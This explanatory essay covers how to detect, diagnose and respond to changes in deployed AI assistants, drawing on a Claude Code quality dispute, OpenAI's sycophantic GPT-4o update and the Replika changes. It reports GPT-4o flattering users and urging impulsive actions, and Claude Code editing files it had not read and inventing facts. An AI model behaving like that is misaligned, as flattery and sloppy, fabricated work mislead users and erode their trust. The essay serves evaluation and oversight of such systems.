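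The report covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April 2026. Its most useful measures are counts of Claude's actions rather than descriptions of how the user felt about them.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
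| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are large differences, and the drop in reading before editing is a plausible sign of careless work. The report's explanation is much less certain. It blames a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from users, which Anthropic introduced gradually in early March. The report estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of a code attached to each block, which had closely tracked the length of the text when it was visible. By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after Anthropic had hidden all the reasoning. So the decline came before the setting, which fits Cherny's statement that the setting changed only what users saw.

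The report may also be largely comparing two models, the second of which Anthropic had announced. According to Cherny, Opus 4.6, which adjusts how long it thinks, came out on 9 February, after most of the "good" fortnight had passed. The user's work changed too. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects, and his requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The good fortnight contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 from 8 to 23 March.

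The complaint also shaped some of the measures. The user wrote a script to catch phrases such as "good stopping point", and it fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before that date. But he had added each phrase after an incident that annoyed him, and the script may not have existed before then. The report also found that the user's own use of the word "simplest" rose by 642%, from about three uses to 18. Claude wrote the report at the request of the user, who already believed that Claude had become worse.

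Anthropic's later account supports the complaint only in part. The reasoning bug it describes would produce the forgetfulness that users described, but the bug began on 26 March, a week before the records end. The length limits came after the records end. The lower default effort matches the report's central claim that Claude was thinking less. However, the report's author said in bcherny's discussion that he had set the effort to the maximum, in which case the new default would not have affected him. The biggest weekly drop in files read per edit since the launch of Opus 4.6, from 5.2 to 2.8, came in mid-February, before any of the three changes.

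There may have been another cause. In a later reply, bcherny examined five transcripts from a different user, whose effort setting was high on every request. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. He suspected the model was allocating too little thinking to some turns, and proposed a setting that would prevent this. One user reported a huge improvement with the setting, but the user who had supplied the transcripts reported the same poor results. Anthropic's post doesn't list this problem among its three causes, so part of what users measured remains unexplained.

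### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Changes in an assistant's character are harder to test for than changes in its quality, because an assistant can get more answers right and still treat its users differently. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

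OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spent a lot of time talking to each new model, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users.

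By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

The favourable metrics were poor evidence because they shared a bias with the training. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. If the trial then measures whether users like the result, a flattering model will probably pass. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. People rated the chatbot with hidden advertisements more highly, so it would also have passed a satisfaction test.

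The testers had an advantage over the trial's users because they knew how the model was supposed to behave and were looking for anything unusual. But it's hard to say how much their unease should have counted, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt that something was off about updates that later proved harmless. If testers have doubts about only one update in ten, those doubts justify a delay and a closer look, but doubts about every update would contain no information. A developer could find out how informative testers' doubts are by recording them before each release and checking them against what happened afterwards.

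### What users said they lost

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older model. It restored GPT-4o within days after protests, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The protests show which behaviours users had come to rely on, but not whether users would have detected the replacements without being told, because OpenAI announced both.

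*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described attachment to it as a companion. Users who relied on it for work complained that GPT-5 was less creative, less nuanced and less dependable on complex tasks. Others objected to its manner, and one said it deflected blame, ignored emotions and made demands. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

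The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, so many of them are not independent reports. People who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Lai also found that many posts objected to losing the choice of model, which a better replacement would not have fixed. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found a similar range of complaints in 61,846 posts up to March 2026, including some about changes to GPT-4o while it was still available.

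One such change lends credibility to complaints that an assistant behaves differently only on certain topics. Wu recounts that OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. That switch could explain a complaint like "it goes cold when I talk about my mother's death, but not when I ask about recipes," and a test on recipes would have missed it.

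In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, loneliness and panic attacks, five times each with GPT-4o and two newer models. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
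| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Chance alone would often produce differences in empathy as large as these. If the conversations are independent, the true difference between GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o probably lies between −0.13 and +0.33, so the study rules out a large loss on this scale. The other two rows changed by more than chance would explain. In a conversation with a minor who disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for detecting the danger in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

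Keeman and Keeman conclude that what users took for lost empathy was a shift from a cautious model that missed crises to an alert one that sometimes said too much. This goes further than their data, because they didn't ask users what was missing. They tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 involved in the August protests. Their system prompt told every model to be warm, which could have removed the difference users felt. The judge's definition of empathy covers attunement and validation, but not humour, rhythm or a shared history. Their result is evidence against the literal claim that empathy declined, but it doesn't show that users were wrong to find the new model different.

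The companion app Replika had already gone through a clearer change of character. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the app stopped taking part in erotic role-play, which had been a paid feature. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a companion that used to respond in kind now replied "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why it had changed or for how long. In March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

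The researchers compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the change, and found reactions typical of losing a human partner, including mourning and worse mental health. They propose that the cause is "identity discontinuity", the perception that the companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier research had found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral traits and personality than by memories. This would explain why a substitute that remembers every detail of a user's life can still seem like a stranger if it is cold.

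The concept describes how users perceive a change, so it doesn't tell an auditor what the operator did. A filter placed in front of an unchanged model can make a companion seem to have died, while a new model with the same manner may go unnoticed. In Replika's case, the useful evidence was the specific behaviour that changed. Users could say what the companion had done before, what it did now and when the old behaviour had stopped, and anyone with a subscription could check.

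### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Some complaints were never settled. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users accused OpenAI in the second half of 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", and the company denied having made significant changes after release.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) seemed to support users' complaints. It compared the March and June releases of GPT-4. In the first version of the study, the March release recognised prime numbers 97.6% of the time and the June release only 2.4%.

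The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. Without checking any numbers, a model that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%. They found that the March release nearly always answered "prime" and the June release nearly always answered "not prime". They made a similar objection to a test of computer code, in which the June release had lost marks for adding formatting around its programs, whether or not the programs were correct.

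Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing. They attributed part of the fall to the June release being less likely to reason step by step when told to. So GPT-4's behaviour had changed between the two releases, and programs that depended on the old behaviour could break. These tests could not show whether the model had become less capable, or confirm complaints about changes later in the year.

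### Why an unchanged assistant can seem worse

People who share their opinion of an assistant are not a random sample of its users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI. If one in 100,000 of them complained of a decline in a week when nothing had changed, there would be 5,000 complaints.

Early results also affect who stays long enough to notice a decline. Suppose an assistant solves 70% of difficult tasks, and people keep using it only if it solves their first three. About a third of them stay. Their success rate starts at 100% and then averages 70%, so they can honestly report that it used to be better, even though the assistant hasn't changed. People who saw an early failure left before they could report an improvement.

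Users who trust an assistant tend to give it harder work. Suppose it succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. A user who gives it one hard task in every five sees it succeed 84% of the time. If hard tasks rise to three in five, the rate falls to 72%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. That 12-point drop is four times as large as the 3% that Anthropic found in its evaluation.

Expectations influence which errors people notice. A user who normally catches 40% of an assistant's mistakes might catch 80% after reading that it has become worse, and would then see twice as many even if the assistant had not changed. In the telephone experiments, warnings did help people notice real changes, but they can also draw attention to faults that were always there. The problem grows when users read one another's posts, because reports from a thousand people who began checking after the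 same viral complaint are not independent.

Novelty wears off as well. An assistant's first poem or program may astonish a user, but by the thirtieth the user recognises its favourite phrases and usual mistakes. In the Claude Code discussion, one commenter blamed such complaints on the "shininess" of new models giving way to higher expectations, and noted that people who complained seldom produced evidence from their old conversations. Another replied that he had given Claude Code nearly the same task twice, two weeks apart, and got much worse results the second time. This is better evidence than an impression because the task hardly changed, but it is only one pair of results.

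These biases can make people believe an assistant has declined when it hasn't, but they don't show that a particular complaint is mistaken. Anthropic's users had the same biases in 2025 and 2026, and the faults were real. It is a mistake for a developer to dismiss complaints because people always complain, or for a user to treat every bad reply as proof of a decline.

### What makes a complaint informative

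A complaint such as "it has become lazy" could come from a user of any assistant in any week. The more useful complaints in these cases had features that the biases don't easily produce.

| Feature | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| It names a behaviour that others can observe, such as Thai words in an English reply | A change of mood or expectations |
| It gives a date, preferably one the user noted before reading other complaints | A rumour; the operator can also check the date against its own log of changes |
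| It repeats an old task with the same input, version and settings | Harder tasks |
| It counts successes as well as failures | Heavier use |
| It identifies who or what is unaffected | A general loss of enthusiasm |
| It includes the full conversation or an identifier for it | A misunderstanding about settings |

Identifiers made a large difference in the Claude Code dispute. When users described a "rush to completion", Anthropic could answer that they had missed the new default. After one user supplied five identifiers, Cherny could confirm that the effort had been set to high and find the turns with no reasoning. Anthropic wrote in its post that feedback submitted through the program and specific, reproducible examples people posted online allowed it to find and fix the problems.

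A single user can produce good evidence from a small set of saved tasks. Suppose she saved 20 tasks in January, of which the assistant solved 18, and runs them again in April with the same settings. If it now solves only 11, shuffling the labels "January" and "April" among the 40 results would produce a drop at least this large only 1.5% of the time. The comparison is fair only if she saved every task she tried in January, because if she kept only the ones that went well, some would fail in April by chance.

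The adviser's client can improve her complaint in the same way. She could write that 44 of the last 97 messages ended with a question, compared with 30% over three years on the same topics, and that the change began in the first week of May. The firm could check those figures and that date, whereas if she wrote only that her adviser doesn't sound like herself, it could answer that everyone has busy weeks.

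## Finding the cause of an alarm and responding to it

Some alarms are false, and a real change can come from the model, its instructions, the software around it or the servers that run it. Anyone who receives an alarm needs to estimate how likely it is to be real and then look for the cause. Sometimes they have to act before they finish, so the response also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

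### How far to believe an alarm

Suppose an auditor tests a service once a week, with 80% power and a 1% false-alarm rate. The service changes 0.86 times a year, the average rate in Chauvin and colleagues' hourly checks. The auditor can then expect 0.86 × 0.80 = 0.69 correct alarms a year. In the other 51 weeks nothing changes, and a 1% false-alarm rate adds 0.51 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

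$$\frac{0.69}{0.69 + 0.51} \approx 57\%$$

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how often the service changes. If it changed once every ten years, only 13% of the same test's alarms would be correct.

A second test on new replies makes it much clearer whether the change is real. After the first alarm, the odds of a real change are about 1.35 to 1. If the second test has the same error rates and also signals a change, it multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.01 = 80, which raises the probability to 99%. If it finds no change, it multiplies the odds by 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.2, which lowers the probability to 21%.

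These figures assume that the two tests make their errors independently. Two tests on the same replies don't, and even tests on separate replies may not. Suppose half of the false alarms come from chance and half from a lasting cause, such as a busier server, that also sets off the second test 80% of the time. Two alarms in a row would then mean a real change only 73% of the time. Repeating a test reduces false alarms caused by chance, but the auditor has to check for lasting causes separately.

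### Tracing the cause

It makes sense to start with cheap checks that could end the investigation:

1. Check that the inputs have not changed. The user may have moved to other subjects or harder tasks, and the existing record is enough to find out.
2. Replay the baseline by sending the old inputs again with the old settings. This holds the user's side fixed, so any remaining difference comes from the other side of the interface.
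3. Compare the bare model with the full product by sending the same inputs through the API and through the app. This can clear the model, or everything around it, in one step.
4. Vary one setting at a time, such as the reasoning effort, a line of the system prompt or the version of the program. If the tester changes two together, the result won't show which one mattered.
5. Inspect separate groups of users, for example by platform or program version, because an average can hide a fault that affects few people. This takes the most data, and comparing 20 groups at a 5% false-alarm rate produces one false difference on average.

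| Result | Where the cause probably lies |
|---|---|
| Old inputs still get the old kind of reply | The user's own tasks |
| Replies to old inputs have changed in both the API and the product | The model or the servers that run it |
| They have changed only in the product, and removing an instruction restores them | The system prompt |
| They have changed only in the product, and an earlier version of the program restores them | The surrounding software |
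| They have changed for some users only | Routing, hardware or a trial of a new version |

A customer can usually do the first three checks and part of the fourth, but only the operator can edit the system prompt or see all the groups. The adviser's client can compare new pension messages with old ones and repeat her quarterly question about fees. She can also telephone the adviser, bypassing the app, which is her equivalent of testing the bare model.

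The third check was useful when users complained about Claude Code in 2026. Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API was unaffected, which left the software built around the model as the likely place to look. In 2025, according to Anthropic, a routing fault affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, but never more than 0.18% of those on Amazon's Bedrock platform. The fault that put Thai characters into English replies did not affect other companies' platforms. A customer who sent the same prompts to two platforms might therefore have found that the weights were not the cause.

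A replay can miss a fault if it doesn't recreate the right conditions. Claude Code's reasoning bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a tester who sent the old messages one after another would never have triggered it. Even after such a gap, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions.

Varying one setting at a time can also mislead when settings interact. Suppose an assistant solves 80% of its tasks, and two new instructions lower the rate to 70% together but have no effect alone. Adding either instruction to the old version will show no harm, but removing either from the new version will bring the rate back to 80%. If instead each instruction is harmful alone and the second adds no further harm, only adding them separately to the old version will reveal the problem. The operator should therefore run both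 tests. Anthropic blamed its length limits "in combination with other prompt changes", and OpenAI believes that several changes that each looked beneficial may together have made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

Users tend to blame the model first. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study by Ben Sghaier, Li, Adams and Hassan, which found that the cause is often the scaffolding, the software that assembles an agent's prompts and runs its tools. The Decoder describes the same pattern in complaints about declining quality. The third check is therefore worth doing early, but the model could still be the cause in any particular case.

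An investigation that finds no major cause may still have missed something. In October 2025, OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding agent Codex found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. OpenAI blamed shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). On 8 January, ten weeks after OpenAI published its findings, a user, Fitch, reported another problem. According to his *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security change released on 1 October made Codex run commands with different settings from those in the user's own terminal. Fitch explains that the fault gave no obvious error message and appeared only in release versions on certain set-ups.

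### Choosing a response

Waiting for more data is reasonable when the evidence is weak, nothing urgent depends on the agent and new outputs arrive quickly.

Once a second test confirms a change, the operator should notify users even if the cause is still unknown, so that they can check important replies. In September 2025, Anthropic told users on its status page that it was investigating degraded quality, before it announced the causes. A practitioner quoted by LeadDev thinks providers should explain what changed, when, who was affected and how they will prevent a recurrence. An early notice may contain only the date and the affected group.

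If the new version is doing harm and the old one is safe, the operator should restore the old one without waiting for a full diagnosis. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, so it first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. Anthropic undid its change to token selection for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the fault on that model.

Undoing a change can cause new problems. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most likely token. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The removal exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. An operator should replay the baseline on the restored version too.

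When a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, the safest response is to return the decision to the human demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues' imitator does this automatically when its models of the person make different predictions, but a client has to decide for herself when to do it.

Suppose the client's 62-message test, which has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, has just signalled a change. The latest message recommends moving some savings to a new fund. If a substitute wrote it, following the advice will cost her $1,000 on average. Calling the adviser costs $150 and will establish who wrote it. Waiting a month costs $20 in lost returns and brings 20 more messages. She would then call if at least eight of them ended with a question, and otherwise follow the advice. The chance of getting at least eight is 75% if the substitute is writing and 23% if the adviser is.

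If $p$ is the probability of a substitute, following the advice now has an expected cost of $1,000p$ dollars. The expected cost of waiting, also in dollars, is

$$20 + p\,(0.75 \times 150 + 0.25 \times 1{,}000) + (1-p)(0.23 \times 150)$$

An alarm multiplies the odds of a replacement by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If the client had put the chance of a replacement at 2% before the alarm, it is now 25%, and if she had put it at 10%, it is now 64%.

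| Probability of a substitute | Follow the advice | Wait a month | Call the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before any alarm) | **$20** | $61 | $150 |
| 25% | $250 | **$137** | $150 |
| 64% | $640 | $264 | **$150** |

Following the advice is cheapest when the probability is below about 8%, waiting is cheapest between 8% and 29%, and calling is cheapest above that. The stakes can matter more than the test. If bad advice could cost her $50,000, calling would be cheapest even at 2%, before any alarm.

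### Why even an improvement needs an announcement

A more accurate assistant can leave its users worse off, because they have learned when to trust the old one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes mistakes about elderly patients, and she no longer checks its predictions for them.

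The researchers tested the idea with online workers who judged whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. The worker could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would only break even. To make money, a worker had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong.

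After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The workers did better if the update introduced no new kinds of mistake, but worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80% if it introduced new ones.

For example, suppose the old Marvin is wrong about 20 of every 100 boxes, all of them blue squares. A worker who has learned this accepts its advice on the other 80 and earns $3.20. The new Marvin is wrong about only 15 boxes, but all 15 are among the 80 on which she accepts its advice. She now earns $2.60 from 65 correct answers and loses $2.40 on the 15 mistakes, for a total of 20 cents.

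Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 65 / 80, or 81%. When they used more data to retrain programs that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, accuracy improved but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Penalizing new mistakes during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

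The experiment compared kinds of update, so it doesn't measure how much an announcement would help. But users who don't know about an update have little reason to relearn where the assistant fails. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people looked for matches to portraits from the American Civil War while a website switched at random between two face-recognition models. Participants reported a change of model in 57% of cases where there had been one and in 62% of cases where there hadn't. The newer model retrieved 76% of the genuine matches and the older one 54%, but participants picked out only 63% of the matches in the newer model's results, compared with 56% in the older model's.

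In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo-identification site that a new model was available, but not how it differed. Seven preferred the new model. Their explanations of how it worked contradicted one another, and some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. A useful notice therefore has to describe the change.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research showing that users often keep trusting an AI after an update makes it worse, and that even a bare notice of an update can help restore trust after a failure. That restored trust may not be deserved, which is another reason to explain what changed. Notices can also have little effect. Anthropic added several reminders about Claude Code's lower default reasoning effort, but most users kept the default.

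### What developers promised after their incidents

OpenAI announced its safeguards in May 2025, after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o. Anthropic announced some in September 2025 and more in April 2026.

| Developer | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Problems of personality, reliability or deception can block a release even if user trials look good |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More weight on hands-on testing, and early trials with volunteers in some cases |
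| OpenAI, 2025 | Tests for sycophancy before release |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Announcements of even subtle updates, with their known limitations |
| Anthropic, 2025 | More sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that customers use |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A check for unexpected characters before new software goes live |
| Anthropic, 2026 | More staff on the exact public version of Claude Code |
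| Anthropic, 2026 | Broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Trial periods and gradual rollout for changes that might reduce quality |

Neither company appears to have published how many faults these measures have caught or how often they delay a harmless update. The clearest evidence about the 2025 promises is unfavourable, because Anthropic's evaluations initially failed to reproduce the Claude Code problems the following spring. But those promises mainly concerned the servers that run the model, and the later faults were in the software around it.

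Anthropic reports one direct test of its automated code review. When given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug in the changes that had introduced it, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false warnings the reviewer gives.

Having staff use the public version would not have been enough to catch that bug, because Anthropic missed it even when testing public versions. A trial period might have helped by giving sessions time to sit idle.

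Gradual rollout has a stronger statistical basis because news and seasonal changes affect users of the old and new versions alike. If a service handles a million tasks a day and gives the new version to 1% of users, it would collect 10,000 tasks on that version in a day, more than enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%. But a trial can miss a problem that the operator doesn't measure, as happened when the flattering version of GPT-4o did well in its small trial.
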